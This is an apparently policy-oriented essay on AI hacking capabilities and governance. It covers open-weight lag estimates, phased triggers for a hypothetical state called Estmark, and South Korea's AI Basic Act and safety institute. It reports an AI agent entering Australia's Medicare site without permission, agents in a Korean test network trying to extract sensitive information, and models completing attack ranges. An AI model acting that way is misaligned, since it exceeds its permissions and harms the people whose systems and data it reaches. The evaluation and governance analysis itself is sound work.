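AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month lag comes from short, separate hacking tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6. The 7-month lag comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI has less confidence in the second comparison because it has few ranges.

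Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, based on an index of cyber tests from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The lag also depends on what officials count as catching up. The British institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs. If one completed run is enough, the open-weight lag on this test was about three months. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of writing attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest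 models did so in 20 on average.

Price matters too, because a criminal can run a cheap model many times. AISI calculated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on the range, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Three phases for Estmark

Suppose Estmark adopts the following phases on 1 January 2026.

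| | Phase 1: watch | Phase 2: test | Phase 3: approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on models | Foreign standards are enough for commercial use, and developers must report incidents | Models need a test before use in sensitive systems, such as the grid | Officials approve each new version in sensitive systems and can suspend it |
| Protection of networks | Operators get ordinary security advice | Operators list every system connected to the internet and fix serious flaws within hours | Operators disconnect systems that they cannot update or monitor |
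| Supply | Officials update the dependence table every quarter | Offices practise switching to a replacement every month | Essential work moves to domestic or partner machines |

The network measures come mostly from advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave organisations in December, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. They were recommendations in Britain, but Estmark would make them compulsory for essential services.

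The officials choose four indicators and two triggers for each.

| Indicator | Trigger for phase 2 | Trigger for phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best result of any model on the 32-step attack | 1 complete run in 10 | 5 complete runs in 10 |
| Open-weight lag on cyber tasks, using the shortest British estimate | Under 6 months | Under 3 months |
| Loss of foreign access | A supplier or foreign government cuts off a service in the dependence table for over a day | The office still has no working replacement after 14 days |
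| Incident on domestic systems | An AI agent enters a public or essential system without permission | An AI-assisted attack stops an essential service for a day or exposes confidential records |

The loss-of-access indicator changes only the supply measures. The other three change the rules on models and the protection of networks. Meeting one of these three starts phase 2, but phase 3 requires two, so that a single odd test result cannot trigger an official approval requirement for every hospital.

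Estmark would have entered phase 2 soon after the first complete run in April. The 6 of 10 runs reported in May would have met one trigger for phase 3. The 4-month lag would have confirmed phase 2 but fallen far short of phase 3. If the tax office had been using Claude Fable 5 when Washington suspended it in June, the office would have switched to its older model within four days, so Estmark would have tightened its supply measures only to phase 2. An intrusion like the one on Australia's Medicare site would also have counted only towards phase 2.

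Estmark would have entered phase 3 only after an attack like the one on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. By early December, that attack had left some of the department's online services down for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Requiring two triggers for phase 3 would have spared hospitals about seven months of official approvals. But operators would have kept their unprotected old systems online throughout, and disconnected them only after the kind of attack this should prevent. Estmark would do better to require disconnecting those systems in phase 2, since that delays no new model.

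The triggers on the 32-step attack are also too close together, because models reached both within about a month. The average number of steps would have given an earlier warning. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and AISI found that it got about as far as Opus 4.5. If Estmark had set its phase 2 trigger at an average of 10 steps, Opus 4.5 would have met it once somebody ran the test. That model came out in November 2025, five months before the first complete run.

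### What a late start costs

AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 4.7). If Estmark had no powers ready when a trigger came, and needed a month to confirm the result and a year to pass a law, task length would grow about 7-fold over those 13 months. If the law took two years, the delay would be 25 months and the growth about 40-fold. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. The 4.1 and 5.0 months in the table are the lowest and highest estimates that the institute got by leaving out one model at a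 time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 13 months | Growth in 25 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 9-fold | 68-fold |
| 4.7 months | 7-fold | 40-fold |
| 5.0 months | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 8 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 11-fold in that time. Most of those duties have nothing to do with hacking, but some cover critical infrastructure.

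Officials can also use the formula to decide how early a trigger should come. Suppose Estmark considers models dangerous once they can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and needs 13 months to put its defences in place. Dividing eight hours by the 7-fold growth over those 13 months gives a trigger of about 70 minutes. If the doubling time were eight months, Estmark could set the trigger at about two and a half hours. At the original growth rate, it could set the trigger at four hours if it passed its law in advance and needed only 4.7 months to act.

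This trend has several limits:

- The institute fitted a curve to past results from a small number of models, and says that the curve is not a prediction.
- It allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, tokens being the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This makes results comparable over time but understates what a model can do with a larger budget.
- Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Experts actually timed just over a third of all the tasks, and the other times are estimates.
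- The tasks are self-contained, and nobody defends the target.

The first models tested after the February estimate were already well above the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks. At a doubling every 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. About eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, which explains part of the difference. The institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the beginning of a faster trend.

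METR's separate measurements of software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, so the upward trend is fairly certain. But a 40-fold increase in task length won't necessarily cause 40 times as much damage, because damage also depends on how many people misuse the models and how well the victims defend themselves. The calculation is therefore a good reason to have the legal powers ready, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen in January 2029.

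### Who measures, and with which test

Developers have a stake in the indicators that govern them, so a company that tested its own model could, for example, stop the test early. Even the British institute measures only the models it can obtain, and Anthropic withheld one from it in September. The institute's newest results, published on 1 December, covered only OpenAI's models. "Best result of any model" therefore means the best result among the models that developers have handed over. Estmark could treat a refusal to hand over a model as a met trigger, at least for the sensitive uses, so that companies gain nothing by refusing.

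Estmark could check at least part of the lag itself, because anyone with enough computing power can test how strong an open-weight model is without asking permission. Its officials should say in advance which estimate of the lag counts. If the trigger is a lag of under six months, the shortest British estimate of 4 months meets it, but Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months does not.

Tests also stop being useful once models pass them every time. The institute spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and a security review supported by the NCSC. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger protection and no planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed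 run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget.

Once models reach a perfect score, the success rate can no longer show further improvement, but time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model cut the time by almost two-thirds and the cost by about 60%, although both models had a perfect score. Estmark could replace a success-rate trigger with one based on cost as soon as any model passes a test in, say, eight of ten runs.

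Officials should also check which test conditions a striking result depends on. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the institute considers its results a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The 14 days for confirmation give Estmark's testers time to weigh such details, but the law should not let them extend the period.

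### Ignored triggers and late alarms

A government can also see the result and do nothing. Britain has some of the best published measurements of AI hacking, but no law requires anyone to act on them. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and Haigh acknowledged that none of his practical advice was new. A company running old, unprotected systems could read all this and leave them as they are.

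Automatic steps would help, but a parliament can remove a trigger it wrote into law, as Anthropic removed its pause pledge. Developers would probably lobby hardest in the weeks after a trigger, when they could name the product the rules would delay. Estmark could make removal harder by requiring a public vote to cancel a phase and by letting phase 3 expire after a year unless parliament renews it, since members might accept a strict measure more readily if they knew it would end.

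Some indicators are met too late, even if the government responds as agreed. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened, so an incident trigger would have started the next phase almost three months late. The loss of a foreign service is just as poor a warning. Estmark would need 150 days to move its hospital records to the state data centre, but the trigger would come only after the cloud company had cut the hospitals off.

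Estmark could watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as new American restrictions on a similar product. Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed the decision. Such signs would sometimes be false alarms, and rehearsing a switch to another supplier does little harm if nothing happens. But no warning is certain to come 150 days ahead, so the hospitals should start copying their records now.

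## South Korea's choices, step by step

South Korea has actually had to make Estmark's decisions, though in a different order. Its parliament passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2024. Seven months later, the government began a programme to reduce the country's dependence on foreign models. In June 2026, the American order against Claude Fable 5 showed how quickly a foreign model could become unavailable.

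### Chips, models and memory

Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, has made the official case for worrying about this dependence. He was the president's senior secretary for AI until mid-2026. In July he told business leaders that states were starting to manage the most capable models like nuclear weapons, so a country needed at least one strong model of its own to withstand export controls, as Kim Hyun-il (2026) reported in *하정우 “이제 AI 모델도 핵무기급 전략 자산…K-반도체 활용해 독자 AI 키워야”*. At his first press conference as vice-chair, Ha argued that foreign open models were not enough, because a gap in access to the best AI would become a gap in almost every industry, according to iNews24's *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야"* (2026).

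A Korean version of Estmark's table might look like this, without the figures in days.

| What Korea uses | Who can stop it | Fallback | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| American frontier models | The developer or the US government | Another supplier or a Korean model | Most of the strongest alternatives are American too |
| Chinese open-weight models | Nobody, for a downloaded copy | Korean models | The developer may not publish the next version |
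| Nvidia processors | Nvidia or the US government | Chips already installed, then Korean ones | Korean AI chips are slow to reach the market |
| Korean models | Nobody, for the copy in use | None needed | The next version needs more Nvidia processors |

Korea's dependence on foreign processors is the hardest to reduce. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised Korea 260,000 processors by 2030, for Samsung, Hyundai Motor, SK and the internet company Naver, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee 2026). Ha thinks the supply is still too small and that relying on a single company is itself a risk. Electricity is another limit, since more than half of the national power company's grid expansion projects are behind schedule, mostly because of slow permits.

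Korea's strongest bargaining asset is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung supply it to Nvidia. Samsung's newest version also passed Google's quality test in December 2025, and the company secured orders for 2026 of more than three times the previous volume. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, lists Korea's control over supply-chain inputs and access to its market among the reasons for Washington to work with it. In his July speech, Ha called memory a powerful card for Korea to play.

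If South Korea banned memory exports in a crisis, it would delay its own order of processors, which contain Korean memory, and its two largest chip makers would lose their best customers. Like Estmark's optical coatings, memory is more useful in negotiations before a crisis.

Korea already had two written promises when the June order came. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with the United States on cooperation "across the full stack of AI hardware, models, software, applications, and standards". In December it became a founding signatory of the Pax Silica declaration, whose members said they would "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the same full stack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, other U.S. partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025). The Commerce Department did not exempt Korean users from the order, and neither text obliged it to.

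Two months before the order, Draudt-Véjares and Lee argued that Korea was using alignment with the United States to gain leverage by making itself hard to replace in American supply chains. They also warned that Korea's advantage in memory was near-term, and that a smaller partner could become locked into American systems or be left without a reliable ally if Washington pulled back. The order supports their warning more than their argument, because Korean users received no exemption even though being hard to replace has brought Korean firms contracts and a promise of processors.

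The study also disagrees with Tran, who thinks South Korea gains by delaying and hedging. Draudt-Véjares and Lee say that Seoul has aligned itself heavily with Washington on technology as well as defence since 2020, so it is not pursuing strategic ambiguity. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports them. Korea signed each American document while its companies kept their Chinese supply chains, which looks more like siding with Washington and limiting the harm than like staying ambiguous.

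### A model built from scratch

In July 2025 the government launched the Indigenous AI Foundation Model Project, which aims to produce Korean language models, and models that also handle images and other data, by 2027. Companies compete in rounds for state support, and each must enter a model it designed and trained from scratch in Korea, not an adapted foreign one.

This rule eliminated Naver, which had started the Korean debate on sovereign AI with its own language model in 2021. Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, the component that turns an image into numbers a model can process. Alibaba could not have withdrawn the encoder after Naver downloaded it, so the rule did nothing to prevent a sudden cut-off. It makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws and as a way to ensure Korean engineers can build the next version without waiting for Alibaba.

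By the end of August, three teams remained. Another company, Motif Technologies, had contested its elimination, and Ha said the government should reconsider whether the competition was still the right way to catch up. The science ministry counts the programme as a success. Asia Today's *‘AI 기본법’부터 ‘예타 폐지’까지…과기부 지난 1년 성과 공개* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that Korea ranks third in the world on Stanford University's AI Index and on a widely used index of model quality. Even in third place, Korea could still be far behind the United States and China, which hold most of the world's computing power.

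### What the AI Basic Act covers

The AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi, Ko and colleagues write in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* that it was the second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, and that it left many technical details to decrees. The act regulates some systems by their use and others by the amount of computation used to train them.

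The use-based category is "high-impact AI". The lawyer Lee Geun-woo of the firm Yoon & Yang sets out its ten areas in iNews24's *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026):

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- healthcare;
- medical devices;
- nuclear facilities;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests;
- decisions about a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening;
- the running of transport systems;
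- decisions by state bodies about public services;
- the assessment of pupils, from nursery to secondary school.

A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if the risk is also serious. Companies have to weigh how many people it affects, how bad a malfunction would be, how often one might happen, and how much a person really takes part in the decision. Lee compares a program that corrects spelling in job applications with one that scores and ranks the applicants. Both are used in hiring, but only the ranking program in effect decides who is rejected.

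A company judges whether its own product is high-impact before offering it, and should keep a record of its reasons even if it decides that the product is not. If the product is high-impact, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the main criteria behind a result, measures to protect users, and published contact details for the person in charge.

The ministry has interpreted the category narrowly. Two days before the act took effect, Kim Kyung-man, its head of AI policy, told reporters that high-impact AI meant systems that work without human intervention. His example was a self-driving car at level 4 or above, which needs no driver under set conditions. Hiring and loan tools were outside the category if a person made the final decision, according to ZDNet Korea. Lee gives companies more cautious advice, writing that if a recruiter simply copies the AI's ranking, the recruiter's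 name on the form will hardly prove that a person decided. Lee's reading protects applicants better, because under Kim's a bank could avoid the duties by adding a button for an employee to approve the AI's decision. The ministry's own guideline also supports Lee's reading, since it includes a question about "substantial" involvement.

The computation category covers safety duties for the most powerful models. A model falls under them if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it uses the most advanced technology, and if it could affect fundamental rights widely and seriously. All three conditions must hold, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). Kim said in January that no model in Korea or abroad met them. Schwab and colleagues classify companies as frontier developers because they have already trained models above 10^26 operations, so the ministry's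 claim probably rests on the other two conditions, which are much easier to dispute than a numerical threshold.

The act does not cover defence or national security, but Korea has voluntarily accepted some restraint on military AI. According to ZDNet Korea, it was one of 61 countries that supported the Blueprint for Action, a 2024 international statement with 20 clauses of minimum guidance on military AI.

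### Fines on hold and few hard questions

For at least a year after the act took effect, the ministry will not investigate or fine companies, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations. Companies must still meet their obligations because, as Lee explains, the government has suspended only the sanctions.

Companies that can't classify a product can apply to the science minister for a ruling, submitting a description of the product and an outline of its training data. An answer can take a long time, so Lee advises companies to allow for the wait when they set launch dates. Companies can also ask a free support desk, which gives advice but doesn't issue rulings. The ministry's released figures come from this desk, so they are only indirect evidence of how many firms want a ruling.

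The desk received 552 enquiries in its first ten weeks, 290 of them online. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 지원데스크, 주간 상담 3분의 1로 '뚝'* (2026) reports that 19.6% of the online enquiries, or about 57, concerned high-impact status. Weekly enquiries fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth, which the ministry took as a sign that companies understood the law better. By late September the online total had reached 461, so the online rate had dropped from about 30 a week to fewer than seven. Companies may well have learned the rules, but they may also have stopped asking because nobody was going to fine them.

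### Borrowed rules and Korean ones

Much of the regulatory part of the act has a foreign counterpart, but Korea loosened most of what it borrowed.

| Korean rule | Foreign counterpart | Korean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ten high-impact areas | The EU's high-risk uses, including infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement | The ministry counts only fully automated systems |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | The same number in California; 10^25 in the EU | Two further conditions must also hold |
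| A domestic agent for foreign companies | The EU's requirement to appoint a representative | Only companies above certain revenue or user numbers need one |
| Industrial support in the same law | None | Over 80% of the provisions promote AI, by the ministry's count |

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls Korea the first country to put AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation into a single statute. An amendment in force since 21 July expands promotion by requiring public bodies to consider AI products and services first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Korea has so far used public purchasing mainly to create demand, whereas Japan uses it to get test evidence from suppliers. A bill before Korea's parliament would, however,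 require public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI.

The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation argues that Seoul's rules in practice reach every frontier developer, because all of them serve Korean users. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI does reach them all, but the safety duties will not apply until the ministry decides that a model meets all three conditions.

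### The AI safety institute

The act puts Korea's AI Safety Institute under the science ministry and tasks it with analysing risks, developing evaluation standards and methods, and working with foreign partners. Its testing has concentrated on AI agents. It has worked with Singapore to evaluate how safely agents handle everyday work such as payments and writing. It has also built an experimental social network used only by agents and staged attacks on five Korean and foreign models there. The agents did not act as a group, but some tried to extract sensitive information, according to Newspim's *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택* (2026), an opinion piece by the consultant Ha Min-hoe. The institute also has an agreement with Canada to share test methods.

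In June it signed one with OpenAI. The two are to share methods for evaluating high-risk areas and develop tests that reflect the Korean language and Korean society. This is a sensible specialism because safeguards that work in English can fail in Korean, and British or American testers have less reason to check. But the published description doesn't mention access to models before release, which Britain's institute has had from most major developers. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다* (2026), a column by the reporter Min Na-ri, lists what Korea has yet to decide: how far developers must open their models to outside bodies, what counts as an incident and when to report it, and who is liable for a broken safety promise.

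Money is short too. The science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and under 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold gap, according to figures that Lee Ju-hee of the governing Democratic Party obtained from the ministry (Park, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The ratio exaggerates the problem, since processors cost far more than people. If a tester costs 200 million won a year, a team of 24 would cost under 5 billion. Britain's spending is a better comparison. In October it announced an extra £120 million for its institute alone, possibly spread over several years, while Korea's whole safety and trust budget for 2027 is less than £20 million.

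### The seminar of 1 October

On 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace frontier AI development. The National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar in Seoul on 1 October to decide how Korea should respond. Ha Jung-woo conceded that AI had become more dangerous, but said Korea had to look for ways to become a leading country with strong capabilities of its own. The committee rejected a slowdown. It wants to build Korean frontier models while speeding up verification and control (Park, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*).

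Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean developer Upstage, gave the industry's argument that a slowdown in Korea alone would make the gap with American companies permanent and deepen the country's dependence on them. He said Korea should first reach self-improving AI, and only then consider safeguards and a slower pace in line with global trends. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to build its own capacity to evaluate and control models and also pursue international cooperation. iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026) summarises these contributions.

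The argument against slowing down is strong but incomplete. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that a country trying to catch up is in no position to discuss it, and Ha Min-hoe notes that private AI investment in Korea last year was less than 1% of the American figure. If three Korean teams stopped training, the danger from the strongest models would hardly change.

Some Koreans also fear a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers and barred everyone else. Lee Kyung-joo (2026), a Seoul Shinmun editor, worries that the United States and China will write AI rules in the same way, and that only countries with their own technology will get a say.

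Kim's order of steps is harder to defend. He named no test that would show when Korea had reached self-improving AI, and he says its developers are behind, so the safeguards might wait for years. Meanwhile, Korean networks are already exposed to the capabilities of American and Chinese models. Testing those models would not slow Korean developers, and Lee Han-ul's proposal shows that a company in the same industry can want both.

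### Where Choi Dae-seon sees a gap

Choi Dae-seon, a Soongsil University professor who heads an AI safety research centre, told the seminar that the existing categories could not adequately manage the risks of frontier AI. He argued that categories defined by a list of uses and an amount of computation do not fit models that can do more and more things and are increasingly hard to predict.

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare site illustrates his point. If the same agent had entered a Korean statistics server, OpenAI would probably have had no duty under the act to tell anyone in Seoul. The agent was researching medical spending, which is not one of the ten areas, and the safety duties would apply only if its model met all three conditions for powerful models.

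It is unclear whether the act requires developers to report serious incidents, even for very large models. Ha Min-hoe writes that it does, but Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding law in force that requires this. Ha wants the act to cover agents and to let companies report near misses without fear of punishment, as airlines do.

The ministry answered in January that the categories are a precaution against future systems and that it will keep revising the law. Members of parliament have since proposed amendments of their own. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic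 Party, would make companies set limits on an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Both address the gap Choi describes more directly than anything in force, but all nine bills were still at an early stage in early August.

### Signing in San Francisco

Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Its second vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, attended, and her requests the next day are the best evidence of why Korea signed. In talks with Jacob Helberg, the American official who had convened the signatories, she sought support for Korean investment projects in the United States and reliable entry for the Korean businesspeople working on them. She also presented plans for semiconductors, data centres and robots, according to The Korea Times' *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment*.

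The declaration was non-binding and named no hostile country, so signing it carried little risk, even for a government that still trades heavily with China. Three countries and the EU attended the meeting without signing, so Seoul could have waited. It isn't clear what Korea will do in the proposed working groups, because the announcement did not list each group's members, according to VOA's *미한 등 10개국, ‘AI 공급망 보호’ 선언…5개 분야 실무그룹 추진*.

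Kim Jina also explained the aims of the AI Basic Act, and Helberg asked about the direction of Korean AI policy. In June, President Trump had told his intelligence services to watch for foreign AI rules that threaten American competitiveness, so a Korean official had good reason to describe the law herself.

South Korea had not signed the September call for control of frontier models when Finland published it. Finland's president has left the statement open to other leaders, so Seoul could still join. Its reasons for staying out can only be inferred, but it was a poor moment for a government seeking investment terms from Washington to back global rules that Trump was rejecting. Lee Kyung-joo's fear of exclusion, however, is an argument for signing, since the call proposes a body in which countries without frontier models would have a seat.

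### Critics of the law

ITIF thinks the act regulates too bluntly. ITIF would drop the computation threshold, because computing power is a poor predictor of risk, and let the safety institute test systems after release, watch for failures and publish what it finds. It would replace paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable results that each ministry sets for its field. It would also scrap mandatory labels on AI-generated content, which it considers easy to remove and of little use against deepfakes.

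ITIF published this before the final decree, whose narrow conditions have removed much of the burden it feared. Its proposal for the institute is still good, since testing products in use would show whether the ten areas are the right ones. But such testing would miss experiments inside a developer, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. A computation threshold that covers unreleased models is a better way to catch those, even if it is a crude measure of danger.

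Companies complain more about uncertainty than about strictness. Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that eight months after the act took effect, companies were still confused about labelling and what counts as high-impact, despite the ministry's detailed guidelines. Of the 461 online enquiries, 212 concerned transparency duties. The ministry has responded with a casebook that explains its reasoning, and says it answered most early online questions within a day on average. It has also told firms that invisible marks are enough for most content and that only realistic fakes need a visible label. One of the amendment bills would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction.

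Civil society groups think the law serves industry. At a meeting with Ha Jung-woo in February, Oh Byoung-il of the Digital Justice Network said that the government had consulted on the act 74 times but only twice with civil society, and that one of those two was an opinion the groups had submitted unprompted. Ha replied that the race between the United States and China had led the government to stress technology, but that it had never placed a low value on people. He also said such meetings would become regular, as Lee Dong-hwan reported in *시민단체 “AI정책, 산업에 치우쳐…안전·인권보호도 책무”…AI수석에 ‘고언’*. Regular meetings would help with future decrees, but they don't change whom the act protects. A worker whose employer uses AI to assign shifts has no clear place among the ten areas, and the proposal to add one came in a bill from the small Progressive Party.

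### What would change Korea's course

Measured against Estmark's phases, Korea has a law with binding duties and a testing body, but it still relies on developers' own commitments for the strongest models. The ministry says no model qualifies for the safety duties, and the institute works with OpenAI by agreement. In practice, Korea is adopting foreign self-regulation standards, even though parliament voted for something closer to a national regime.

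Korea uses two criteria to decide where security restrictions on AI apply. Its civilian rules depend on what the AI is used for, as set out in the ten areas. The state's model competition restricts components by origin, so Naver could not use a Chinese component that any Korean business may download. Korea has no security restriction based on capability yet, but Kim Sung-won's bill would add one. Kim Sung-han's idea of separating consumer AI from national security technology would fit the civilian rules, because it also depends on what a product is for.

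The government has published goals and dates but hardly any conditions for changing its policies. Ha calls the years to 2030 a "golden time" for Korean AI. He has also said that the state could withdraw its support once people are willing to pay for Korean AI services, according to Ahn (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*. That condition applies to industrial support. The suspension of fines can end from 22 January 2027, but the ministry has not linked that date to what models can do. At the doubling time that Britain's institute estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows about six-fold in a year.

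The closest thing to a safety trigger is the exception for deaths and serious rights violations, which allows investigations and fines during the suspension. It applies case by case and only after harm has occurred, so a fatal accident would expose the company involved to a fine without changing the rules for others.

Korea could do better without creating a new institution. Kim Sung-won's bill would give the state power to designate dangerous models, and parliament could add a published test to the bill. Any model that completed a named simulated attack in, say, one run out of ten would face the safety duties, regardless of how much computation its training took or whether its developer was Korean. Officials could run the test on open-weight models themselves, but for closed models they would need access that the agreement with OpenAI does not clearly give them.
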